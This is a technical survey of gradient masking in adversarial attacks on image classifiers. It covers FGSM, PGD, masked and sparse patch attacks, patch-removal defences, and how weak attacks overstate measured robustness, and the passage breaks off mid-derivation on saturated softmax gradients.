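# Gradient masking and the measured robustness of models under iterative attack

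## What an iterative attack measures and what gradient masking is

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, computes a score for each class on a fixed list, and outputs the class with the highest score. Small, well-chosen changes to the pixels can often change that output while the picture looks the same to a person. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) includes two seemingly identical photographs of a stop sign, one of which a neural network labels as a yield sign. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces the term to work by Szegedy and colleagues from around 2014, though Dalvi and colleagues had fooled spam filters by editing e-mails as early as 2004.

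Evaluators measure a classifier's robustness by attacking it. The usual attack is iterative. It makes a series of small changes to an image, using the model's gradient to choose each one. Papers report robustness as the share of test images that the model still labels correctly after the attack, so the figure depends on the attack as well as the model. If the gradient doesn't guide the attack toward changes that cause errors, the model will still correctly label some images that a better attack would have made it misclassify. This failure is called gradient masking, and it has led to many robustness claims that were later disproved.

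### The terms of an attack

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example for a classifier $c$ and an image $x$ with true label $c^*(x)$ as an image $x'$ for which the distance $D(x, x')$ is small and $c(x') \neq c^*(x)$. The threat model specifies how small the distance must be. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and argues that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to falsify.

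The attacker may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed under a stated norm, usually defines the attacker's capabilities. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value, the $\ell_2$ norm measures the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, and the $\ell_0$ "norm" counts the pixels that differ. A common $\ell_\infty$ budget for small colour photographs is 8/255, which lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

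A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights and therefore its gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or has no access at all, but can still succeed. Papernot and colleagues had only the labels that a network hosted by the company MetaMind returned for their queries. They trained a substitute model on those labels, computed adversarial examples on the substitute, and found that the hosted network misclassified 84.24% of them. This is called a transfer attack because the attacker computes the example on one model and tries it on another.

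Carlini and colleagues argue that evaluators should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, and should run adaptive attacks, which are designed against that particular defence. They also note that robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, but not the reverse. A white-box attacker can always ignore the extra information it has about the model and do what a black-box attacker does.

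### One gradient step, and then many

The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is large when a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the true label $y$ of image $x$ a low probability. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss, whereas the attack keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$ to raise it. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases.

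Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign comes from approximating the loss near $x$ as a linear function of the perturbation $\delta$. The gain in loss is then about $\sum_i \delta_i g_i$, where $g_i$ are the entries of the gradient. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, each $\delta_i$ can lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, so each term is largest at $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, and the total gain is $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Because the sum runs over all pixels, imperceptible changes can raise the loss a lot. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$ although no input moves by more than $\varepsilon$.

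For logistic regression, a linear model, FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to attack a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, on pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

A neural network is not linear, and the straight-line approximation may fail well before the perturbation reaches the edge of the budget. The natural remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. That is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, promoted as the strongest attack that uses only gradient information:

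$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{x+S}$ is the projection, which replaces any point outside $x+S$ with the nearest point inside it. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the projection clips each coordinate to its allowed range.

If a pixel's original value is 120 on the scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 keeps it between 112 and 128. If earlier steps have brought it to 127 and its gradient entry is positive, a step of size 2 moves it to 129, and the projection sets it back to 128. The attack does this for every pixel at once, keeps the values within the valid range for an image, computes a new gradient at the resulting image and repeats. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 iterations, as many as convergence required. The update uses only the gradient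 from the model, and if the gradient is wrong, the loop still finishes and returns an image.

Mądry and colleagues had evidence that PGD searches well. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would find much better perturbations, but conceded that isolated points of much higher loss might exist. This evidence covers only the networks they tested. A model with a useless gradient could also produce tightly clustered losses, because every run would stall near where it began.

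### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

Two quantities need separate names. True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which no allowed perturbation causes an error, and Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, define it in essentially these terms. Measured robust accuracy is the share of test inputs still classified correctly after the attacks that the evaluators ran. Every input that counts towards the measured figure is either safe or an input on which the attack failed, so

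$$\text{measured} = \text{true} + \text{share of breakable inputs that the attacks missed}$$

The last term cannot be negative, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy for those inputs. The two are equal only if the attacks found an adversarial example for every input that has one.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) states the same relation in terms of loss. It defines a model's obscurity to an attack as the worst loss within the budget, averaged over inputs, minus the average loss the attack achieves. The paper points out that, unlike ordinary test error, which is an unbiased estimate, a figure from an attack is always biased towards making the model look better. A bigger test set doesn't reduce this bias, because it isn't sampling noise.

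The gap can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two defences. Uesato and colleagues compared two defences on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, at the same $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. PixelDefend, which cleans up the image before classifying it, had 75% accuracy in their rerun of its original evaluation. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which trains the network on PGD examples, had 47%. Under stronger attacks, PixelDefend's accuracy fell below 10%, while that of adversarial training stayed close to 47%.

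Evaluators can tighten the upper bound on a model's robustness by running several attacks and counting an input as robust only if none of them succeeds. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) does this for networks that label every pixel, using the most damaging of three attacks on each image. It still warns that the result may overstate robustness.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a verifier, which tries to prove that no allowed perturbation changes an input's label. Unlike an attack, a verifier can underestimate robust accuracy, because it may fail to certify an input that is safe. In an example that Maleki and Adibi give for a network trained on MNIST (images of handwritten digits), two verifiers together certified 36% of inputs and the upper bound was 48%, so the true robust accuracy was between those figures.

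### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

Papernot and colleagues introduced gradient masking as a category of defences that construct a model which "does not have useful gradients". Their example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns an input the label of the closest stored example and gives the attacker no gradient to follow. They pointed out that these defences hide the directions in which the model is sensitive but do not remove them, so an attacker can discover them by other means.

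In one of their experiments, they trained a classifier on FGSM examples with $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and then attacked it at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. FGSM computed on the classifier itself, with full access to it, succeeded 10.12% of the time, while FGSM computed on a substitute and transferred to the classifier succeeded 38.54% of the time. Adversarial examples must therefore have existed for at least 38.54% of the inputs, and the direct attack missed most of them.

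*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) illustrates the difference between real and apparent robustness using a point, an arrow for the gradient, and the boundary beyond which the label changes. In a robust model the boundary is further from the point, while in a masked model it is just as close as before but the arrow no longer points toward it.

Gomes tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 16/255. Its accuracy was 71% on clean images, 77% under FGSM at 8/255, and 0% under PGD at the same budget. A network trained on PGD examples at 8/255 had an accuracy of 35% under FGSM and 29.5% under PGD. When Gomes followed the gradient direction away from the image in masked networks, the loss rose sharply and then dropped again, so a single full-length step landed beyond the peak. PGD's shorter steps worked against this form of masking. The usefulness of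 a gradient therefore depends partly on the attack that uses it, and Gomes argues for treating masking as a matter of degree.

Athalye and colleagues narrowed the term. They speak of obfuscated gradients when the design of a defence necessarily causes gradient masking. The design may include an operation with no usable derivative, or randomness at test time, or a chain of computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes on the way back. (They found obfuscated gradients in seven of the nine defences they examined from a 2018 conference.)

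The FGSM-trained network above falls outside this definition because nothing in its architecture blocks the gradient. Its gradient is misleading because of the parameters it learned in training. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains that a flexible enough model can satisfy single-step adversarial training either by having no high-loss inputs nearby or by making the single step bad at finding them. Masked gradients therefore include all obfuscated gradients, as well as some that are learned in training.

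Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients can both arise by accident, so intention does not distinguish them. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) explicitly counts unintended cases as gradient masking. Masking can also occur without a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in trained classifiers of voting data and traces them to the limits of floating-point arithmetic. The same work describes masking as an incorrect estimate of the gradient during a white-box attack. That description is too narrow for learned masking, because the FGSM-trained network's gradient can be accurate and still point the attack in the wrong direction. Papernot and colleagues describe masking in terms of the gradient's usefulness, which covers both cases.

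### The attacker's mask and the model's masking

The literature also uses "mask" for something that belongs to the attacker. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) describes a matrix with the same dimensions as the image, holding 1 where the attacker may change a pixel and 0 elsewhere. In an attack on face recognition that confines the perturbation to a pair of eyeglass frames, the attacker computes the full gradient and keeps only the entries inside the frames. This is a perturbation mask. *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals* (2020) puts such a mask $m$ into the PGD step as

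$$\alpha \cdot m \odot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and calls the attack masked PGD. The vocabulary invites confusion. A "masked gradient" may be one in which an attacker has deliberately set some entries to zero, or one that the model has made useless.

A perturbation mask shrinks the set of allowed perturbations from $S$ to a subset $S_m$. Any image that is safe against everything in $S$ is also safe against everything in $S_m$, so true robust accuracy against the restricted attacker is at least as high as before, and often higher. Gradient masking raises measured robust accuracy without changing $S$ or true robust accuracy.

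When an attack fails, the evaluator has to work out why. If a perturbation confined to a small patch fools a model on few images, the patch may be too small to do harm, the gradient inside it may carry no signal, or both. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking, if a model did have adversarial inputs, "would the adversarial evaluation detect these inputs?"

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) tries to answer this for a family of classifiers by repeating the evaluation with an attack that needs no gradient and instead estimates the slope from small random changes to the input. This attack was weaker than PGD for all but one type of model, and the paper treats that as confirmation that those models do not mask their gradients. The inference is shaky because the gradient-free attack used only 16 random samples per estimate for most models, and a weak second attack would have done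 worse than PGD whether or not PGD was missing adversarial examples.

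## Attacks that restrict the perturbation with a mask on the gradient

Masked PGD is the ordinary PGD loop with a perturbation mask $m$ in the update. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, each iteration computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S_m}\big(x^t + \alpha \, m \odot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $S_m$ contains the perturbations in $S$ that are zero wherever $m$ is zero. Pixels with $m = 0$ keep their original values, provided the attacker also masks the random perturbation from which PGD usually starts.

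An attack can apply the mask in several equivalent ways. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *PatchZero*, run the PGD update and keep only its values inside a rectangle. Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, multiply the perturbation by the mask before adding it, so the network receives $x + m \odot \delta$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $\delta$ is then $m \odot \nabla_x L$, so it doesn't need to be masked separately.

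Patch attacks often drop the small limit on how much each pixel can change, because a sticker can be any colour. *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals* tested masked PGD on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with patches covering at most 6.25% of the image. The attack succeeded in 15.89% of attempts when each pixel could change by up to 8/255, in 62.77% at 64/255, and in 82.21% when the pixels could take any value.

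### A mask that really does stop the attack

For a linear classifier, the cost of a mask to the attacker has an exact formula. Call the score of the true label minus the score of its closest rival the margin, and suppose that a perturbation $\delta$ lowers the margin by $\sum_i w_i \delta_i$. The derivation is the same as for FGSM, except that the sum runs only over the inputs inside the mask:

$$\max_{\delta \in S_m} \sum_i w_i \delta_i = \varepsilon \sum_{i:\, m_i = 1} |w_i|$$

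Suppose a linear classifier has four inputs with weights 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the margin is 0.4, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The full attack lowers the margin by $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ and causes an error. An attack confined to the first input lowers it by only 0.3, which leaves a margin of 0.1. No attack on that input alone can lower the margin further, so the classifier is robust to this attacker.

That robustness depends on the mask and the budget. If the attacker can also change the second input, the reduction is 0.4 and the margin is zero. If the attacker can change the third input as well, the reduction is 0.45 and the classifier makes an error. Changing the first input alone causes an error once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $0.4/3$, or about 0.133.

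An attacker who can choose any $k$ inputs gains $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the $k$ largest absolute weights. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) uses the same sum to bound the first layer of a network when the attacker can change any $k$ pixels. In the example above, the first input is the best choice for $k = 1$, so every one-input attack at this budget fails.

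### A mask under which the gradient vanishes

Now suppose the mask leaves one pixel free. It starts at 0.2, can take any value between 0 and 1, and gives the classifier a margin of

$$0.3 - 2\max(0,\, x - 0.6)$$

Below 0.6 the margin doesn't change with $x$, so its gradient at the original image is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD started there never moves, however many iterations it runs. But the margin is negative for every $x$ above 0.75, and at $x = 0.9$ it is $-0.3$. Trying 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on finds an error at $x = 0.8$.

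In both examples the evaluator records a failed attack, though only the linear classifier is safe. Random restarts would help find the other classifier's error. A uniformly random start lands above 0.6 with probability 0.4, and from there the gradient leads to the error, so ten random starts all miss it only about 0.6% of the time. Restarts help less when an error requires several pixels to leave their flat regions at once.

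Whether the image is safe also depends on the budget. If the pixel could move by at most 0.5, it would stop at 0.7 with a margin of 0.1, and the image would be safe even though the gradient at the start is just as useless.

A zero gradient can also be accurate. If a label doesn't depend on the masked pixels at all, the gradient there is zero because changing them has no effect, and no scan would find anything. Nakka and Salzmann attack segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a street scene. They perturb one region, such as the road, to change the labels of cars and pedestrians elsewhere. The labels barely changed in FCN, an older network that relies mostly on nearby pixels for each label. In newer and more accurate networks, which use context from across the image, labels changed far from the perturbation.

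Lost gradients hinder an attack restricted by a mask more than a full-image attack. When the gradient vanishes in one region of the image, an attacker who can change every pixel can use pixels elsewhere, but one limited to a small patch may have no others to use.

### Choosing where the mask goes

Some threat models fix the location of the patch, as with the eyeglass frames. In many other cases the attacker can put the patch wherever it works best. Chiang and colleagues therefore define robust accuracy against patches as the share of images that the model labels correctly for every allowed patch at every allowed location:

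$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\ \min_{p \in \mathbb{P},\ l \in \mathbb{L}}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x, p, l)) = y\big]$$

Here $A$ pastes patch $p$ at location $l$, and the bracket is 1 if the network $f$ still gives the true label $y$. Testing one random location per image gives an upper bound on this quantity that can be very loose. In the linear example, a mask that lets the attack change only the fourth input yields a gain of 0.05, a sixth of the gain from the first input.

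*Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals* reports both per-location and per-image success rates for attacks on a classifier with a patch detector. An attack designed against the detector, with unrestricted pixel values, succeeded at 32.05% of patch locations on average. For 87.8% of images, it succeeded at one or more of the 40 locations tested. The paper adds that there are 676 possible locations, and that searching all of them would probably bring the per-image rate to 100%.

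The detector's average performance also obscured the problem. For unrestricted patches at random locations, it almost always ranked attacked images above clean ones. But for 92% of images, an attacker who knew nothing about the detector found a location that evaded it at the default setting by trying many. If misses are independent, a miss rate below 1% per location is enough to produce this result over several hundred locations.

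Trying every location is expensive. A 5×5 patch fits into a 32×32 image in 784 places, and each needs its own attack. Nakka and Salzmann use the gradient to narrow the search instead. They divide the allowed region into separate patches with masks $M_1, \dots, M_T$, let the attack perturb all of them, and add a penalty to the loss that the attack minimises:

$$\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|M_t \odot \delta\|_2$$

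Because the norms are not squared, the penalty pushes a patch's perturbation toward zero with constant strength even as the perturbation shrinks. Perturbations that contribute little therefore reach exactly zero, and the attacker keeps the remaining patches. This method has the same weakness as any gradient search, because a patch with a flat gradient at the start appears useless whether or not it contains an error.

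### Sparse perturbations and Sparse-PGD

A sparse attack limits how many pixels change and often lets each changed pixel take any value. The attacker has to search for both the mask, which selects the pixels, and their new values. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) write the perturbation as $\delta = p \odot m$, where $p$ holds a proposed change for every pixel and $m$ is a mask with at most $k$ ones.

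Gradient steps can't update a mask of zeros and ones directly. Sparse-PGD therefore keeps a real-valued score $\tilde m$ for each pixel and sets $m$ to 1 at the $k$ pixels with the highest scores. Each iteration makes two updates:

$$p \leftarrow \Pi\big(p + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L \odot m)\big)$$

$$\tilde m \leftarrow \tilde m + \beta\, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_\delta L \odot p \odot \sigma'(\tilde m)$$

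The projection $\Pi$ keeps pixel values valid. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\sigma'$ is its derivative. The formula for $g$ leaves out the step that selects the top $k$ pixels because that step has no useful derivative.

The first update multiplies the gradient by $m$, so it changes $p$ only at the pixels that the mask currently selects. With $k = 20$ on a CIFAR-10 image, the other 1,004 pixels keep their random initial values. These values affect the second update, because $g$ contains $p$. A pixel outside the mask gains score only if its stored change happens to point in a direction that raises the loss. So a pixel that would cause an error if it were bright can stay out of the mask because its stored value is dark.

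Zhong and Liu replace $m$ in the first update with $\sigma(\tilde m)$, which is positive everywhere, and call the result the unprojected gradient. Since the update uses only the sign, the stored change now moves by a full step $\alpha$ at every pixel where the gradient isn't zero. They found that the original gradient is better at refining the pixels already selected, while the unprojected one explores more widely, so they run both in their full evaluation.

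The mask can also get stuck, because it changes only when the ranking of the scores changes. If the attack has not succeeded and the mask has not changed for three iterations in a row, Sparse-PGD draws new random scores.

Zhong and Liu measured the effect of several of these choices on a single network, which they attacked by changing 20 pixels. A simpler attack called PGD₀, which takes ordinary gradient steps and projects the result onto the allowed number of pixels, left a robust accuracy of 49.4% when run without restarts. Splitting the perturbation into $p$ and $m$ weakened the attack and raised accuracy to 58.0%. The real-valued scores lowered it to 33.9%, and the random redraws to 18.1%. This 40-point range comes entirely from differences in the attack.

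That experiment used only the original gradient, so assessing the unprojected one requires comparing the two versions across networks. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for some of the CIFAR-10 networks that Zhong and Liu attacked with 20 changed pixels. Sparse-RS is a random search that doesn't use gradients. In the last column, an image counts as robust only if all three attacks fail on it.

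| What the network trained on | Original gradient | Unprojected gradient | Sparse-RS | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ perturbations (GD) | 9.0 | 15.6 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| $\ell_2$ perturbations (DM) | 13.5 | 12.0 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| $\ell_1$ perturbations (Fast-EG) | 18.1 | 18.6 | 24.6 | 16.8 |
| PGD₀ perturbations (PGD₀-T) | 27.3 | 37.9 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Sparse-PGD perturbations (sAT) | 75.9 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
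| Sparse-PGD perturbations (sTRADES) | 84.6 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |

The unprojected gradient was a stronger attack than the original gradient on five of the 15 networks in this comparison, weaker on nine, and tied on one. It is therefore a poor replacement for the original gradient, but useful when run in addition to it.

The last three rows show gradient masking. The sAT network keeps about 75% accuracy under either version of Sparse-PGD but only 36.2% under Sparse-RS. That figure may be too high, since Sparse-RS was still finding new errors when it reached its limit of 10,000 iterations. The PGD₀-T network keeps 61.1% accuracy under PGD₀, the attack used in its training, but only 4.9% under Sparse-RS.

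Zhong and Liu attribute the masking to the shape of the set of allowed perturbations. The average of two 20-pixel perturbations can involve 40 pixels, so the set is not convex, and the projection often moves an update far from the gradient direction. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the same projection applies to the networks trained on $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ perturbations, and Sparse-PGD beat random search on those. Training on a particular sparse attack may also have made gradient search less effective against the last three networks.

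### Masks on features instead of pixels

In malware detection and tabular data, the mask applies to features instead of pixels. A malware author can usually add an unused function to a program without changing what it does, but removing a function it needs would break it. The attacker may therefore change a function's feature from 0 to 1 but not from 1 to 0, so the mask has to depend on the sign of the gradient. In a table of loan applications, a mask might keep the applicant's age fixed and let the attacker change the requested amount.

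When features are yes-or-no, the attacker has to round the result of a gradient attack to get a valid input. A feature that rises from 0 to 0.4 rounds back to 0, so the attack may return the original input even though it seemed to make progress. If the mask leaves only a few features free, trying every combination takes little compute and shows whether any of them fools the model. Ten free features, for example, have 1,024 combinations.

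### Steps that the mask shortens

When the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, each free pixel moves by $\alpha$ whatever happens elsewhere in the image. Attacks with an $\ell_2$ budget usually divide the gradient by its length instead, and the order of operations then matters. If the code normalises the full gradient $g$ and applies the mask afterwards, the length of the step is

$$\alpha\, \frac{\|m \odot g\|_2}{\|g\|_2}$$

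If a mask keeps 1% of the squared gradient norm, each step is a tenth of its intended length, because $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$. A hundred iterations then cover at most the distance of ten full steps. The attack may run out of iterations before it succeeds, and the model will then look robust to small patches only because the steps were too short.

The remedy is to apply the mask before normalising. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) does this in a black-box attack that uses only the predicted label. The attack starts from an image of the target class and moves towards the original in random steps. It masks each step to give more weight to pixels where the two images still differ, then rescales the step to unit length. On a classifier for ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, masking and rescaling together raised the success rate within 15,000 queries from 33%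 to 44%. The contribution of the rescaling alone is unclear.

Normalising after masking is also risky, because if the masked gradient is almost zero, dividing by its length turns rounding error into a full-sized step in an arbitrary direction. Sparse-PGD skips the score update when the length of its gradient is below $2 \times 10^{-8}$. Evaluators can check whether the masked gradient contained any usable signal by recording its length before rescaling.

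A step size that works well for one kind of mask doesn't always work well for another. Zhong and Liu extended Sparse-PGD to patches and used it to place a single 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10 images. The measured robust accuracy of one network was 58.1% with a step size of 0.25, which works well for scattered pixels, but 26.7% with a step size of 0.0125.

### Controls for a masked attack

The simplest control is to run the same attack without the mask. If pixel values are unrestricted, the unmasked attacker can replace the whole image, so an attack that still fails must be flawed. Success without the mask is less informative, because the unmasked attack could succeed against both the linear classifier and the one with the flat region, and the evaluator would still not know why the masked attack failed.

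True robust accuracy can't rise as the mask grows. If measured accuracy does rise, the attack with the larger mask has missed errors that the attack with the smaller mask found.

The results of Zhong and Liu appear to contain such a case. Their combined attacks left the sTRADES network with 61.7% accuracy when the attacks could change any 20 pixels. In a separate experiment that limited the attacks to two 3×3 patches, a network trained against scattered pixels had 46.7% accuracy. Two 3×3 patches contain at most 18 pixels, so the 20-pixel attacks could have made the same changes. If the two experiments used the same network, as the identical clean accuracy of 89.8% suggests, its true robust accuracy against 20 changed pixels is at most 46.7%, and the 61.7% figure is at least 15 points too high.

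Moving the mask tests whether it was badly placed. To test whether the gradient inside the mask is uninformative, the attack can search there without gradients. Scanning possible values is enough for one or two free pixels, but larger masks need a random search such as Sparse-RS or Square Attack.

Agreement between attacks is only weak evidence that they have found all the adversarial examples. Zhong and Liu also trained a network against 5×5 patches and attacked it with one such patch. Three quite different attacks left nearly the same accuracy: 72.9% for random search, 73.1% for an existing gradient attack that also searches for the best location, and 73.3% for Sparse-PGD with the unprojected gradient. But Sparse-PGD with the original gradient lowered accuracy to 56.0%.

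Large patches also need to be compared with plain patches in the same places, because a patch can cause errors just by covering the object. Xu and colleagues replaced patches in satellite images with a plain colour, using the patches' true locations. With plain patches covering 9% of the image, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.8%, so about five points of the damage required no adversarial pattern.

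A robustness figure for a masked attack means little unless the paper also states the mask's size and shape, the rule for placing it, the per-pixel budget and the step size. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) reviewed defences for systems that locate objects in images and found that earlier studies used different parameters, attacks and patch placements, which made them hard to compare fairly. Mask size and budget can interact strongly. When Zhong and Liu confined an attack to a circle of 208 pixels, robust accuracy fell from 44.2% to 8.8% as the per-pixel budget rose from 8/255 to 64/255. With a 1,747-pixel mask shaped like the letter A, accuracy was only 2.0% at 8/255.

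### Defences that blank out suspicious regions

Patches tend to look unlike the rest of a photograph, and many defences try to find and remove them before classification. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) calls this a prevailing approach. It also notes that earlier evaluations of such defences used only patch attacks, so their results don't cover patterns spread over a larger surface.

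The PatchZero defence of Xu and colleagues has a detector that estimates, for each pixel, whether it is part of a patch. The defence turns these estimates into a map $M$ that is 0 on suspected patch pixels and 1 elsewhere, widens the suspected area by a few pixels, and gives the classifier the image

$$x' = x \odot M + \bar{x} \odot (1 - M)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average pixel value of the dataset.

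This removes the gradient where a patch attacker needs it. If the detector finds the whole patch, $M$ is 0 there, and small changes to the patch have no direct effect on $x'$. They could affect $x'$ by changing $M$, but $M$ comes from a threshold, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. Masked PGD run on the complete system therefore stalls, as it did with the single pixel in the flat region, even though a patch that the detector would miss may still exist.

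Xu and colleagues attacked their own defence in two ways. The first attack used only the classifier's gradient. The second, an adaptive attack, also included the detector and replaced the threshold with a smooth sigmoid when computing gradients. They also trained the detector on patches from this adaptive attack. The patches covered 2% of each ImageNet image and had random locations.

| Robust accuracy on ImageNet | Masked PGD | Masked AutoPGD |
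|---|---|---|
| No defence | 14.35% | 9.40% |
| PatchZero, attack ignores the detector | 75.60% | 76.80% |
| PatchZero, adaptive attack | 55.46% | 70.02% |

AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, was the stronger attack on the undefended classifier. Its weaker result in the last row may be due to its smaller budget, since it could change pixels by only 0.3, while PGD could change them by the full range of 1.0. The lower figure, 55.46%, is the relevant one for an attacker who can print any colours.

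Even that figure is probably too high, because Xu and colleagues didn't search for the best location. They also ran masked PGD for 100 iterations with a step size of 0.01, so a pixel could cross the full range only if every step went in the same direction. The defence still seems to provide some protection against this attack, as accuracy stayed about 41 points above the undefended classifier's.

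Two earlier defences, local gradient smoothing (LGS) and digital watermarking (DW), did much worse. LGS dims areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and DW blanks areas where the gradient of the loss is unusually large. Chiang and colleagues attacked both on ImageNet with patches of 42×42 pixels placed only in the corners. Accuracy with LGS was 78% when the attack ignored the defence and 14% when the attack included it. With DW, accuracy fell from 56% to 13%. Patches of 60×60 pixels reduced accuracy to 3% with LGS and 5% with DW.

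The inventors of LGS claimed that it resists attacks that approximate its gradient, and *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) seems to support them. Its attack used an approximated gradient and broke DW, but LGS lost only about seven percentage points. The experiments used different networks and patch sizes, so the comparison isn't exact. But Chiang and colleagues computed the gradient through the smoothing operation itself and found that this gave enough signal, even though other parts of LGS are not differentiable. A small drop under one approximation may therefore only mean that the approximation was poor.

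An attacker can also get past a detector without using its gradient. *IAP* (2025) produces patches that are hard to see, by choosing their location and limiting how visible the changes are. It computes the patches on the classifier alone, then passes the patched images through the defence. It succeeded every time against SAC, a defence that finds patches with a trained segmentation network, while the best of the other patch attacks in the comparison reached 11.6%. Someone who tested SAC with only those other attacks could have concluded that it was robust, because they all made conspicuous patches that SAC can find.

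Zheng and colleagues tested 11 patch defences on object detectors and concluded that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass them. They also found that a defence's accuracy at locating patches poorly predicted how well it protected the detectors. NAPGuard located patches best, but NutNet protected the detectors better, even though its accuracy at locating patches was only average.

Defences that used complex or random components held up relatively well in their adaptive tests. This may be real robustness, but complexity and randomness also make gradients harder to use, so these are the defences whose robustness a gradient attack is most likely to overestimate.

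## Saturated outputs that shrink the gradient to zero

In the one-pixel example above, the gradient was zero because the margin was flat around the image. An attack can also compute a zero gradient where the margin is steep. PGD usually works by increasing the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks as the predicted probability of the true label approaches 1. When that probability is close enough to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and the classifier's output is called saturated.

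### The gradient of a confident classifier

Let $z_i$ be the logit of class $i$, the score a network gives that class before it turns scores into probabilities. The softmax function computes the probabilities as $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the cross-entropy loss for the true label $y$ is $-\log p_y$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, write its gradient with respect to the image as

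$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

The probabilities sum to 1, so $1 - p_y$ equals the sum of the other $p_i$, and the terms pair up:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

Each $\nabla_x(z_i - z_y)$ is the direction in which class $i$'s logit increases fastest relative to the true label's, and $p_i$ is its weight. If $p_y$ is 0.999999, the weights add up to one millionth, and the gradient shrinks in proportion.

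A small gradient does not by itself weaken PGD, because the attack either keeps only the gradient's signs or rescales it. In exact arithmetic, PGD would take the same steps however small the weights became.

### What single precision loses

Networks usually run in single precision, which stores each number in 32 bits. Take a classifier with two classes, the true label and a rival $r$, and call the gap between their logits $\Delta = z_y - z_r$. The exact gradient is

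$$p_r\,(\nabla_x z_r - \nabla_x z_y), \qquad p_r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta}}$$

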